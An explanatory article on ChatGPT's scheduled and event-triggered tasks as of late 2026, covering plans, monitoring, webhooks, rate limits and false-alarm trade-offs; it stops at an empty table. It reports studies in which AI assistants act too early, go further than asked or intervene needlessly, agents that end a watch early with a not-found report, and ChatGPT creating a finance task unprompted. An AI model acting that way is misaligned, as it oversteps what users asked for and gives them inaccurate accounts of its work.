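# ChatGPT scheduled tasks: free access and app triggers

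## What OpenAI changed on August 25, 2026

A scheduled task is a saved prompt that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs later without the user sending it again. For example, a user could ask once for a summary of the financial news at every market close. ChatGPT would then look up the news, write the summary and send a notification each trading day, even if the user didn't have the app open. Each execution of the task is called a run.

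OpenAI has offered scheduled tasks to paying subscribers since January 2025. On August 25, 2026, it opened them to free accounts, let paying users start a task from activity in another app, and let users share tasks with one another. OpenAI announced the changes in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) under the heading "Scheduled tasks can respond to app updates and be shared", with free access at the bottom of the entry. The technology site Engadget led with free access in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool*.

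A free account can now have up to three tasks active at once. Each can run once or repeat at most once a day. The user picks a part of the day, such as the morning, and ChatGPT chooses the exact time. OpenAI calls this a flexible scheduling window. According to Engadget, OpenAI's suggested uses include travel alerts for a coming trip and notices of new films on a streaming service. A delay of a few hours does little harm for most tasks like these.

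Subscribers to Plus and Pro, the two upper plans for individuals, got event-triggered tasks, which start when something happens in an app. The first triggers were new messages in Gmail, new messages in a channel of the workplace chat service Slack, and activity on a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on the code-hosting site GitHub. In OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT drafts next steps after a client gives feedback in Slack, or summarizes an email announcing that registration for something has opened. If a step requires the user's approval, the task pauses until the user has reviewed it.

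OpenAI made task sharing available to everyone on a personal plan, free or paid. The recipient of a shared task can read and change the instructions, connect their own apps and schedule an independent copy.

### Connected apps, polling and webhooks

A connected app is an outside service, such as Gmail, that the user has authorized ChatGPT to read or act in. After the user links a Gmail account in ChatGPT's settings and grants permissions, ChatGPT can search the inbox during a conversation or a task run. Since July 2026, OpenAI has distributed these connections through plugins, which are packages that can combine an app with reusable instructions for a particular kind of work.

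Software has two common ways to detect a change in such a service. One is polling, which means checking at intervals. OpenAI's help article for the feature, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, gives an example in which a user asks to be told when a package arrives and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of Gmail. An email that arrives just after one check waits almost an hour for the next. If emails arrive at random times, the average wait is half an hour, or twelve hours for a daily task. Most checks find nothing but still require the model to run.

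With a webhook, a service sends a message to another program's web address when something happens, so that program doesn't have to keep checking. OpenAI said the point of the August change was to let work continue without repeated checks for updates. However, someone has to build support for each kind of event, which is probably why the first list of events was so short. OpenAI probably kept polling as well because it works on anything ChatGPT can read, including an ordinary web page.

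OpenAI calls these "webhook-triggered tasks" in the August notes, but event-triggered tasks in the help article and in the setting that administrators use to allow them.

In August, only Gmail, Slack and GitHub could trigger scheduled tasks. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI removed that limit by letting supported plugins start work in ChatGPT when something changes in a connected app. The plugins do this through events in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Many connections between AI applications and outside services use MCP. It lets a service's developer describe the service's data and functions once for all compatible applications, so the maker of each application doesn't have to write a separate connection for each service.

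The Fortune article *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) defines an agent as a program that can carry out assignments on a user's behalf autonomously. Unlike a chatbot that only replies with text, an agent can also open files, search an inbox, fill in a form or send a message, and it decides the order of the steps itself. ChatGPT Work is ChatGPT's agent mode, and event-triggered tasks run there. A simple reminder does not need an agent and can run in the ordinary chat.

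Individuals can choose among ChatGPT's Free, Go (the cheapest paid plan), Plus and Pro plans. Organizations can buy Business, which OpenAI called Team until 2025, or the larger Enterprise plan. Edu is for educational institutions, and there is a separate version for healthcare. Members of an organization's plan share a workspace, whose administrators can withhold features that the plan includes, so a feature "available" on a plan on August 25 may not have been available to every member.

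### From Tasks to ChatGPT Work

The feature began on January 14, 2025 as a beta called Tasks, for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. As Dyos described it, users could ask for a daily reminder to practice the guitar or a digest of the day's financial news, and ChatGPT would notify them by email or on their phones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that the company would concentrate on agents in 2025, and Bloomberg reported that a more capable agent, Operator, would follow later that month. Dyos explained Operator as essentially Tasks with the added ability to write code or book travel. The comparison was loose, since Tasks is defined by its scheduling rather than by the range of things it can do, as an agent is. But it was a fair forecast that OpenAI would combine scheduling with agents, which took a year and a half.

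In September 2025 OpenAI added Pulse, a daily briefing for Pro subscribers. ChatGPT chose the subjects for Pulse based on the user's interests and past chats, whereas with a task the user decides in advance what ChatGPT should look up. The two overlapped, since a user could write a task that asked for a morning briefing, and in June 2026 OpenAI stopped maintaining them side by side.

OpenAI announced the end of Pulse on June 17, 2026, along with a rebuilt version of scheduled tasks. Pro users kept Pulse until July 1. OpenAI advised anyone who still wanted daily updates to ask ChatGPT to schedule a briefing based on their interests and past chats. The August release was therefore more generous than its place at the bottom of the entry suggests. One task a day is enough for a morning briefing, so free users can now set up a rough equivalent of Pulse, which OpenAI had reserved for Pro users.

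The most visible part of the June update was the Scheduled page, which users open from ChatGPT's sidebar. It shows all active tasks and when each will next run, and users can pause, resume, edit or delete them there. Before that, the feature was easy to miss. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, admitted to never having thought of asking the chatbot to do something in the future, and suspected that many Engadget readers had not either. OpenAI also said that all tasks had become faster and more reliable, but published no figures with the announcement.

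The same update introduced the flexible windows that free accounts would later get, and it let monitoring tasks search the web and connected apps. A monitoring task checks repeatedly for a change and notifies the user only when it finds a relevant one. In June these tasks could run at most once an hour, and TechRound reported OpenAI's statement that scheduled tasks did not support webhooks. A subscriber could therefore have ChatGPT watch an inbox only by checking it at intervals, which caused delays. TechRound thought the hourly limit made the feature less suitable for businesses that need constant monitoring. The August triggers removed that obstacle for three apps.

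OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026, between the two releases. It described Work as an agent for longer, more involved jobs that can do research, work across connected apps and files, and produce finished documents, spreadsheets, presentations and websites, while the user follows its progress and approves important actions. Work replaced ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help page for that earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and directs readers to Work.

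Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got Work first. Plus and Business users got it over the next days, as OpenAI also announced in *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the release notes for the Business plan. Free and Go users did not get Work on the web or on phones. People create event-triggered tasks there, and the tasks run in Work, which is enough to explain why OpenAI left both plans out of the triggers in August. OpenAI did not say whether it withheld Work from them because of cost, safety or a wish to sell subscriptions.

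In its July announcement, some six weeks before the August release, OpenAI wrote that Work could use scheduled tasks that "repeat on a schedule or trigger". It named no app or event and gave no instructions for setting up a trigger. The August entry is the first to provide these details, so August 25 is the better date for the start of the feature, although OpenAI evidently had it in mind when it launched Work.

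In a separate entry on August 25, OpenAI announced one other change that helps ChatGPT work while the user is away. For Plus and Pro subscribers, the browser inside ChatGPT Work can now act on some websites that require a login. The user signs in once, ChatGPT continues from there, and the session may stay open for later jobs. OpenAI promised that Work would always ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as a payment. The entry covers jobs that users start themselves and doesn't mention scheduled tasks.

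### Which plans got what

Press reports and OpenAI's own pages disagree about who could do what in June and in August. The most likely position is this:

| Plan | Scheduled tasks before August 25 | Event-triggered tasks from August 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | No | No |
| Go | Yes, from June 2026 at the latest | No |
| Plus and Pro | Yes, since January 2025 | Yes |
| Business | Yes, since January 2025 (as Team) | Very probably |
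| Enterprise and Edu | Yes, from June 2026 at the latest | Only after an administrator allows them |

Go is the plan most often missing from lists of who had access to the Scheduled page before August. OpenAI's June release notes named Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, and Engadget repeated those four in August when it described who already had access. Taken literally, these lists would mean that Go subscribers, who pay, had to wait until August like free users.

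The other evidence from June strongly suggests that Go users could already schedule tasks. A June 17 post from the official ChatGPT account, reproduced in *ChatGPT introduces a dedicated hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), lists Go first among the plans. The June version of OpenAI's help article, *Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT*, allowed Go users up to three active tasks. IT Brief New Zealand reported both versions, leaving Go out of the rollout but including it in the limits. OpenAI would have had no reason to set a limit for a plan that could not create tasks, so the omission in the release notes looks like an oversight. The August entry is consistent with this. It describes scheduling for Free users but not for Go users, and mentions Go only to include it in sharing and exclude it from the triggers. In August, then, free accounts got the same number of active tasks that Go already had.

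Engadget wrote that event-triggered tasks were going to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users that day, while the consumer notes list only Plus and Pro. The two accounts differ because OpenAI keeps separate notes for its larger customers. According to the August 25 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), members of Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces could also create the new tasks, but only after an administrator had switched on the "Allow event-triggered scheduled tasks" permission, which is off by default.

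Engadget correctly included Enterprise, but "starting today" was slightly overstated, because employees had no triggers that afternoon unless an administrator had already turned them on. OpenAI was more cautious with triggers than with Work itself, which it had by then enabled by default for Enterprise and Edu members. It also warned healthcare customers that its agreements on handling patient data do not cover these tasks, so members must not use them for protected health information. In all these organizations, members can share a task only within their own workspace, a tighter limit than on personal plans.

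Business users probably got event-triggered tasks on August 25 or within days of it, without needing an administrator to allow them first. Engadget gives the August 25 date. OpenAI's help article, as of November 2026, confirms that Business has the feature and does not list Business among the plans whose administrators must first allow it. The consumer notes do not mention Business, but this is weak evidence against the date because the same entry also omits Enterprise, for which OpenAI announced the feature on the same date.

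Some reports from June 2026 described scheduled tasks as running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but this appears to be a leftover from the January 2025 beta. By June 2026 OpenAI was calling GPT-5.5 Instant its most-used model in ChatGPT, and its help text that month listed all ChatGPT models as supporting tasks except the Pro models, the slower ones it reserves for the hardest questions. By November OpenAI had loosened the wording to "eligible ChatGPT models", with the choice depending on the task, the plan and the workspace's settings. Two people who schedule the same prompt on different plans may therefore get answers from different models.

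## Tasks that run at set times or watch for a change

### A morning briefing, from request to deletion

Someone with a free account who wants the news every morning can type the request into an ordinary conversation, for example: "Every morning, send me five short news items on European politics and energy prices, with links." They can also select New task on the Scheduled page and enter what ChatGPT should do and when. ChatGPT saves a prompt and a schedule, and if the request came in a conversation, it confirms the task there. Selecting the task's title opens a panel for editing it. OpenAI's example of this panel shows a reminder of a mother's birthday, with a custom repeat setting and no end date.

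The saved prompt is worth reading because every run starts from it and the user won't be there to clear up a misunderstanding. For example, "energy prices" could mean crude oil or household electricity bills. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks*, a walkthrough for new users, recommends doing the job once in a regular chat, refining the result until it looks right, and only then telling ChatGPT in the same chat when to repeat it. In its example, ChatGPT prepares meeting briefs from Google Calendar and Gmail at 9:00 every weekday. The scheduling prompt tells ChatGPT to use each day's meetings and the latest emails, and not to send messages or change events. A prompt for a news briefing similarly needs to state the period that the news should cover.

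The run starts some time the next morning. The user's phone and computer can both be off, since a web search needs nothing stored on either. The model follows the saved prompt, searches the web, writes the five items and posts them in the task's conversation. For a free account, the model is probably GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI began giving Free and Go users in ordinary chats on October 8, 2026.

ChatGPT then sends a notification by push message, email or both, depending on the user's settings. To get push messages on a phone, the user has to create a task in the mobile app and grant permission when the app asks. Browsers ask for permission separately. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*, warned that without these permissions, alerts have a good chance of going unnoticed. A missed alert matters less for a briefing, which the user can find in the conversation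 later, than for a reminder to call someone at noon.

OpenAI compares the Scheduled page to an inbox. Opening a task there shows its latest result and run history, so a user can check whether the briefings have become repetitive. Pausing a task keeps its prompt and schedule and frees a place under the plan's limit on active tasks. Deleting a task leaves the conversation and its old briefings in place. But OpenAI says that deleting or archiving the conversation pauses the task, so someone who tidies up old chats can stop the morning news by accident.

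### Flexible windows and exact hours

A subscriber on an eligible paid plan can ask for the same briefing at exactly 7:00, or for an update every hour. Free users can only choose a window, such as morning, afternoon or night. OpenAI doesn't say when each window begins or ends, so a free user can't count on having the briefing in time to read it on a 7:30 train.

The window also affects what the prompt should ask for. Suppose the morning window runs from 6:00 to noon, and ChatGPT runs the task at 6:15 on Monday and at 11:45 on Tuesday, 29 and a half hours later. If the prompt asks for news from the past 24 hours, no briefing covers five and a half hours of Monday's news. Asking for the past 30 hours would close the gap but would repeat some items. If the task runs at a fixed time, such as 7:00, asking for the past 24 hours is enough.

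OpenAI has given no reason for the windows, but a likely one is to spread the load over the day, since people tend to pick round hours. As an invented example, if a million users wanted a briefing at 7:00 and each run took one minute, OpenAI would have to process 200,000 runs at once to finish by 7:05, but only about 4,200 at once over a four-hour window. The trade publication CMOtech US made a similar inference about the June limits, writing that OpenAI appeared to be balancing demand for automation against the cost of running jobs in the background. The windows also give free users a reason to subscribe, and OpenAI may have had both aims.

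Paying users can also choose a window for tasks that don't need an exact time, such as a weekly reading list or a monthly reminder to back up photos.

### Monitoring tasks

The briefing arrives every day, whatever the news. A monitoring task, such as the Gmail check for a package, is supposed to send nothing until it finds something. Sood's examples include tracking a product launch and the status of an upcoming event. On a free account, a monitoring task can check only once a day, which is fine for a product launch but rather slow for learning that a package has been delivered.

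OpenAI says that monitoring tasks can use information from previous runs, but doesn't specify what ChatGPT keeps. How much a task needs this information depends on the request. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on monitoring work, distinguishes absolute from relative conditions. "Tell me when this post reaches 100 likes" is absolute, so the agent can check it by looking at the page once. For a relative condition, such as "Tell me when it gets 100 more likes", the agent also needs to know the starting count. Even an absolute condition needs some memory if the task continues after the first alert, because most people want only one alert if a flight stays under €200 for a week.

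A monitoring task can also stop when it meets an end condition the user has set, such as delivery of the package. This avoids unnecessary checks but makes a mistaken alert more harmful. If the model mistakes an "out for delivery" email for proof of delivery, it sends a false alert, the task ends, and the user never hears about the actual delivery or a failed attempt. A more specific end condition, such as "stop only after the carrier confirms delivery", reduces the risk.

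The hardest part is deciding whether a change is worth a notification. OpenAI promised in June that users would hear only when there was "something worth reporting", but has not described how ChatGPT decides this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* describes alerts "only when something actually changes". That is a lower standard, because web pages change constantly in ways few people want to hear about, such as when advertisements rotate or counters increase.

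Two of the methods other developers have published show what the decision can involve. The simpler is a waiting tool that Maldaner and colleagues built for their agents. It saves the text of a web page and takes a new copy every second. An ordinary program compares the copies and discards any changes it has already processed. The tool sends only the remaining text to the language model and asks whether it satisfies the user's condition. If it doesn't, the tool keeps waiting.

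The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with a broader task: it reads a phone's incoming notifications, and the user may not have asked it to look for anything in particular. For each new event, it retrieves related recent events, the user's ongoing affairs and a stored profile. It then estimates whether to step in now based on the matter's urgency and consequences, the strength of the evidence and the effort the user would save. One of the report's examples is a scheduled morning brief that combines the user's commitments with live weather and commute conditions. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks are probably closer to the waiting tool, because the user states what to look for, but "worth reporting" suggests that the model also has some discretion.

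### False alarms and missed changes

A monitoring task can go wrong by notifying the user of something that doesn't matter (a false alarm) or by staying silent about something that does (a missed change). Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. How to balance them depends on what each would cost. Let p be the probability that a change matters to the user, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Notifying has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Notifying is therefore better when

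p > F / (F + M).

If missing a recall notice for a child's car seat would be 99 times as bad as a needless alert, ChatGPT should alert the user whenever the chance that the notice applies is above 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for celebrity news, the threshold is 50%.

*PRISM* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this rule. Its system estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it, and requires a higher probability of acceptance when the need is less likely. It reasons at greater length only when a case falls near the threshold. It produced fewer false alarms than several simpler designs without missing more real needs. ChatGPT has no such setting, so the user has to explain in the prompt how much a needless alert matters compared with a missed one.

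SentinelBench is the test closest to a ChatGPT monitoring task. It has 100 tasks on imitation websites, including an email service, a stock broker and a calendar, where scripted events unfold over ten minutes. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end. Without these tasks, an agent could score well by always announcing the event shortly before time ran out. Maldaner and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, either the waiting tool described above or a plain "sleep" command that required the model to check the page again itself afterward.

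| GPT-5.4 on SentinelBench | With the waiting tool | With the sleep command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event never happens (20 tasks) | 95% | 70% |
| Agent only has to watch (38 tasks) | 92% | 76% |
| Agent also has to act (42 tasks) | 50% | 60% |
| All tasks, ten minutes | 75% | 68% |
| All tasks, stretched to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task, ten minutes | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median cost per task, 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |

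The same model did much better at pure watching when a simple program decided when it should look. With the sleep command, it often stopped early. In some tasks where nothing happened, it ended the watch by reporting that it had not found the event, which is closer to stopping early than to a false alarm. GPT-5.4 handled relative conditions as well as absolute ones, but the older GPT-4o, using the waiting tool, succeeded on 23% of tasks with relative conditions and 50% of those with absolute ones.

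These results are fairly encouraging for ChatGPT. Its schedule starts each check, so the model has no long wait to abandon, although it could still wrongly decide that the end condition has been met. But users will want to watch for things over weeks, and Maldaner and colleagues reported results only for tasks of up to 40 minutes. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes a system that monitors for hours or days, adjusting how often it checks and managing what stays in the model's context, the text it works from. A later section covers how errors build up over many runs.

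In SentinelBench the user says exactly what to look for. Results are worse in studies where the assistant must decide for itself whether to speak, as it must when judging what is "worth reporting". *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and marked the moments when people turned to an AI assistant. Given the preceding five minutes of activity, models had to tell those moments from similar ones when the person had not sought help. Prompted directly, six models caught between 81% and 97% of the real needs (recall), but only 51% to 61% of their interventions came at the right moments (precision). Judging by the published figures, about half of the test moments were real needs, so the models were barely more precise than an assistant that always interrupted, which would have had a precision of about 50%.

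They were also old models, including GPT-4o mini. Tang and colleagues raised a small open model's accuracy from 57% to 74% by training it on 741 examples from real users. Training it on the same number of artificial examples raised its accuracy only to 62%.

Newer models still tend to act too early or do too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 400 scenarios built from simulated email, calendar, chat and other apps, stopping each scenario at various points to see what the model would do. Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models and rejected 3,575. In 61% of the rejected responses, the model had acted too early or gone further than it should. Acting too early was almost three times as common as acting too late.

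The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable response 73% of the time, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 70%. Both held back in about three cases out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna held back in fewer than 3% and was acceptable 52% of the time. OpenAI made Luna the default for free accounts in August, shortly before it gave those accounts scheduled tasks. The result may not carry over to ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, because OpenAI has since replaced Luna as the default and Pei and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's own scheduling. They also designed the scenarios to contain particular kinds of needs, and note that their rates do not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use.

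In *HALO*, the judges accepted 59% of responses that merely drew the user's attention to something if the model had first read relevant records or files, and 41% if it hadn't. Part of that gap came from differences in the models and situations involved. Comparing responses at the same points in the scenarios and adjusting for differences between models reduced it to about nine percentage points. A task that tells ChatGPT which inbox or web page to check before sending an alert should therefore do somewhat better than one that doesn't.

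Asking ChatGPT to send only important alerts may not be enough to prevent unnecessary ones. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four models watched a simulated student work through 1,500 problems, seeing the student's reasoning a little at a time. The models intervened in 90% of cases, on average less than a fifth of the way through. People who did the same job on a set of brain teasers intervened less often and later. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference. When they could see the complete reasoning and whether the answer was right, they intervened in 54% of cases, close to the 57% in which the student had gone wrong. Tutoring differs from package tracking, but the study suggests that a condition ChatGPT can check, such as a price or a named sender, works better than "only tell me if it's important".

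Developers can also make deciding whether to speak a separate step. *ProACT* (2026) did this for assistants in group chats, and the share of GPT-5.4's behavior that judges found appropriate rose from 65% to 90%. In some of the remaining errors, the assistant stayed silent when it should have spoken, such as when someone's question had gone unanswered.

Even a relevant message can come at a bad time. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days as an assistant made 229 unrequested suggestions about their code. The programmers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had committed finished work, but dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, after they had turned down an edit by the AI. In an earlier study of programmers, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), people engaged with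 53% of 398 interventions, found 12% disruptive, and ignored or overlooked the rest.

An exact hour is valuable because it lets a subscriber schedule the briefing for a natural break, such as breakfast. With a time window, ChatGPT picks the moment, which could fall in the middle of a meeting. The harm is small if the user has chosen email, which can wait. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presented 30 people with scenarios of unrequested help and found that they often rejected it when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted help that the assistant prepared while they slept, even if they had to correct it. A briefing that is ready before the user wakes up fits this preference.

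### When a task goes quiet

When a monitoring task sends nothing, it is normally because nothing relevant has happened, but the task may also have stopped. A task pauses when its conversation disappears, and it may also pause because it needs something from the user, such as approval for an action, or because it is inactive. OpenAI doesn't say what counts as inactivity or how long a task must be inactive before it pauses. The June announcement said that "unattended tasks" might pause after a while, which The Decoder took to mean that the user had gone inactive.

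If that reading is right, the rule is reasonable for a briefing that nobody opens, but it suits a task that watches for something like a waiting list reopening less well. Such a task might correctly produce nothing for months, and a user with no results to open could easily seem to have lost interest. Anyone who depends on one can check the Scheduled page now and then, or ask for a short report on every run so they notice if the reports stop.

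OpenAI says the user's computer must stay on, with the ChatGPT desktop app running, if a task needs local files or a skill (a saved set of instructions for a kind of work) that exists only on that computer. A 7:00 briefing that draws on a local spreadsheet would therefore not run if the laptop were off. Tasks that need only connected apps can run on the web, or in the cloud if the desktop app offers that choice.

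OpenAI says scheduled tasks don't work with voice chats, GPTs or locked chats. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users customize for particular purposes. OpenAI plans to retire them in favor of plugins, so this limitation should matter less over time. Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October, are conversations that users hide from their regular history and open with a PIN or their device's authentication. Before locking a conversation, users have to delete any tasks that belong to it, even paused ones.

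Users can create a task inside a project, a folder-like space in ChatGPT for related conversations and files, but the task can't open the project's files. For example, if a student kept a course syllabus in a project and asked for a weekly reminder of the reading, the task would not be able to access the syllabus. Copying the reading list into the prompt avoids the problem.

### The weekly finances update

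When a user connects a bank or investment account to Finances, the part of ChatGPT that shows spending, bills and investments, ChatGPT may create a scheduled task called "Weekly finances update" without being asked. OpenAI says people who already used Finances may get a one-time notification when the task appears in their account. Finances launched for Pro users in the United States in May 2026 and reached Free and Go users there in October, so the task can now appear on free accounts too.

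A weekly spending summary is sensible to offer someone who has just connected a bank account, and many users would probably have asked for one. But the judges in *HALO* often rejected this kind of unrequested initiative, and the summary involves unusually private information. If it counts as an active task, as its place on the Scheduled page suggests, it also takes up one of the three a free user can have. The user can pause or delete it on that page without turning off other ChatGPT notifications.

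## Tasks started by an email, a Slack message or a pull request

Subscribers on Plus or a higher plan can replace the hourly Gmail check for a package with an event-triggered task, which runs only when a matching email arrives. Only a few kinds of events can trigger a task, though. Most web pages don't send a notice when they change, so watching one still requires a monitoring task.

### From an email to a summary

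Suppose a parent with a Plus subscription wants to know as soon as a swimming school emails that registration for its next course is open, because the places fill within hours. The parent connects Gmail under Settings > Apps and then opens ChatGPT Work on the web or in a mobile app. According to OpenAI, the desktop app can display existing event-triggered tasks, but users can't create them or edit their trigger conditions in it.

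In Work, the parent describes the event and what should follow, such as "When the swimming school emails that registration has opened, tell me the dates, the price and the deadline, and give me the link." The parent then reviews three fields, Trigger, Condition and Prompt. OpenAI doesn't define them, but the names are fairly clear. The Trigger would be a new message in the parent's Gmail account. The Condition would limit this to messages from the school's address, perhaps with "registration" in the subject line. The Prompt would contain the instructions for the run.

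The Condition needs the most careful check. A filter for "registration" misses an email headed "Sign up now for spring", while a filter for the school's address catches it along with every invoice and newsletter. For something this urgent, it is probably best to filter by sender only and use the Prompt to tell ChatGPT to ignore emails about anything else. The task will run a few times unnecessarily, but the child could lose a place if it misses an email.

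The parent should also check which account the task uses. Since August 28, subscribers have been able to connect several Gmail accounts to ChatGPT, so a task could watch a work inbox while the school writes to a private one. This mistake is hard to notice because the only symptom is that nothing happens. OpenAI advises reviewing the app, account, event, conditions and instructions before relying on a task. A more convincing check is to temporarily put a second address of the parent's own in the Condition and send a test message from it.

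Once the parent completes any authorization ChatGPT asks for, the task appears on the Scheduled page. It may not run for weeks. When the school's email arrives, OpenAI's systems detect it through Gmail, compare it with the Condition and start a run in Work. The model follows the saved Prompt, reads the email and writes the summary, and ChatGPT notifies the parent. If the parent had also asked ChatGPT to reply to the school and reserve a place, the run might then have paused for approval.

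If a task doesn't run when expected, OpenAI suggests checking the Scheduled page for a paused task or a pending approval, and checking that the app account is still connected and authorized. As with a monitoring task, hearing nothing doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong.

### What can start a run

A new Gmail message can start a task, and the user can filter messages by sender or subject. OpenAI mentions no filter for labels, attachments or the text of the email. A request that depends on the text, such as "when a landlord offers a viewing", therefore needs either a condition that a model evaluates or a prompt that sorts the emails after the run has started.

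A new message in a Slack channel can start a task. The user has to add @ChatGPT to each channel that the task monitors, and other members can see it there. OpenAI doesn't list direct messages among the supported events.

Activity on a GitHub pull request can start a task if the user has authorized the repository. The repository must be on github.com, which appears to exclude the copies of GitHub that some companies run on their own servers. Pull request activity includes opening the request, adding changes, commenting, asking for corrections, and merging or closing it. OpenAI says that it supports some pull request activity but doesn't list which kinds. A team that wants one summary per pull request would need to make sure that the task starts only when someone opens one, because a task that responds to every change could produce a dozen summaries of the same work.

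OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate tools for examining code. Event-triggered tasks seem better suited to related work, such as explaining a proposed change to a manager who doesn't program.

Scheduled tasks can use bank data from ChatGPT Finances and health records from ChatGPT Health, but OpenAI says neither can start an event-triggered task. For example, a subscriber can ask for a spending summary every evening, but not for a message each time a payment leaves the account.

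A task that posts in the same place it watches could trigger itself. Suppose a task answers every new message in a Slack channel. Its answer is also a new message, so it could start another run, which would post another answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether its software ignores ChatGPT's own posts. If the user has to approve each answer before it is posted, the loop stops at the first one. Limiting the task to messages from named people would also prevent the loop.

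### How the three services announce events

OpenAI describes these tasks as webhook-based but has not published the internal design that connects them to Gmail, Slack and GitHub. The methods these services offer to outside programs are public and differ quite a bit.

Gmail keeps a numbered history of the changes to each mailbox. *MCP Events* (Alexander, 2026), a design draft for the Model Context Protocol, shows how a program can use it. The program first gets the current number from Gmail. Later it requests all changes since that number, picks out the messages that match the user's filter, and saves the new number for next time. If the program is offline for an hour, it can still find the emails that arrived in the meantime.

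This is polling. A program can avoid constant requests by having Google notify it when a mailbox changes, through Cloud Pub/Sub, Google's service for passing messages between programs. The notification includes the new history number but not the email, so the program still has to fetch the email itself. The program also has to renew the arrangement at least once a week, or the notifications stop.

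Slack sends the app the message itself, either by posting each event to a web address or by delivering it over a connection that the app keeps open. An app normally gets messages only from channels it belongs to, which is very likely why users have to add @ChatGPT to each channel.

GitHub's system is the clearest example of a webhook. The receiver registers a web address and chooses which kinds of events to receive, and GitHub posts a description of each one to that address. Alexander notes that GitHub gives every delivery a unique identifier and lets the receiver supply a secret for signing it. The identifier helps the receiver recognize repeat deliveries, and the signature helps it reject forged ones.

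A user can't tell which of these methods OpenAI uses. If its software checked Gmail for changes every few seconds and then started a run, the result would look much the same as with a webhook. The user would notice the delay before the run starts, but OpenAI has published no figures for it.

### Runs and delays

If events arrive at random times, a task that checks for them every T hours runs 24/T times a day and has an average delay of T/2 hours, so halving the delay doubles the number of runs. An event-triggered task avoids this trade-off because it runs about once per matching event, however quickly it responds.

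| Method | Runs a day | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily check | 1 | 12 hours |
| Hourly check | 24 | 30 minutes |
| Check every two minutes (ChatGPT doesn't offer this) | 720 | 1 minute |
| Event trigger, 3 matching events a day | About 3 | Not published |
| Event trigger, 60 matching events a day | About 60 | Not published |

An event-triggered task needs fewer runs than an hourly check when fewer than 24 matching events arrive a day. With more than 24, the hourly check needs fewer runs because one run can handle everything that arrived in the past hour.

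This break-even point doesn't depend on how much work each event involves. Let c be the fixed usage per run, such as loading the instructions and opening the app, and w the usage for handling one event. With n events a day, the hourly check uses 24c + nw and the trigger uses nc + nw. The difference is (24 − n)c, so w drops out. Handling ten emails together may use less than handling them one by one, which would favor the hourly check somewhat. OpenAI says that a completed task in an ordinary chat can use some of the plan's allowance even if it posts no update, so runs that find nothing still matter to the user.

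The bigger uncertainty is what happens to events that don't match. An ordinary program can compare a sender's address with a filter with very little computation. But in OpenAI's example of drafting next steps after a client gives feedback in Slack, something has to read each message and decide whether it contains feedback. If a channel gets 200 messages a day and three of them contain feedback, the task might need three runs or 200. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model checks the condition before a run starts, or whether a run counts toward the user's limits if the condition isn't met. For a busy channel where the condition depends on what people mean, an hourly monitoring task may well use fewer runs.

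An hourly check may also give better results than a trigger, because people often spread one thought over several Slack messages. Suppose a client writes "Looks good overall", then "but the second page is wrong", and five minutes later "actually, let's drop that page". A task that runs on the first message drafts next steps as if the client had approved the work, while an hourly check usually includes all three messages. A user who prefers the trigger can tell ChatGPT in the prompt to read the latest messages in the channel before drafting anything, but this won't help if the client hasn't written the later messages yet.

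Pull requests have a similar problem, because programmers often push a correction minutes after the original change. Emails are usually complete when they arrive, so Gmail is probably the best fit of the three for a task that responds at once. How much speed matters depends on the request. The parent might lose a place in the swimming course by waiting half an hour, but a summary of newsletters can wait until the evening.

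### A burst of 100 messages

OpenAI limits event-triggered tasks to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day, counted across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. Since 24 × 30 is 720, a user who stays within the hourly limit will almost always stay within the daily one, so the hourly limit is the one people will run into. For example, a support channel that gets 40 messages an hour for eight hours gets 320 in total, less than half the daily limit. But a task that needs one run per message can run only 240 times in that period, so 80 messages don't get a run.

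Bursts of messages are even harder to handle. Suppose a company's website goes down and people post 100 messages in its Slack channel within ten minutes. If each message needs its own run, the first 30 use up the hour's limit and 70 are left over. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would process those later or drop them. It does say that multiple events "may be grouped together", which would reduce the number of runs, but it doesn't say when this happens or how many events a group can contain.

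The table shows what each possibility would mean if all the messages arrived at the start of an hour and the limit reset at the start of the next.

| How ChatGPT handles 100 messages | Runs in the first hour | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
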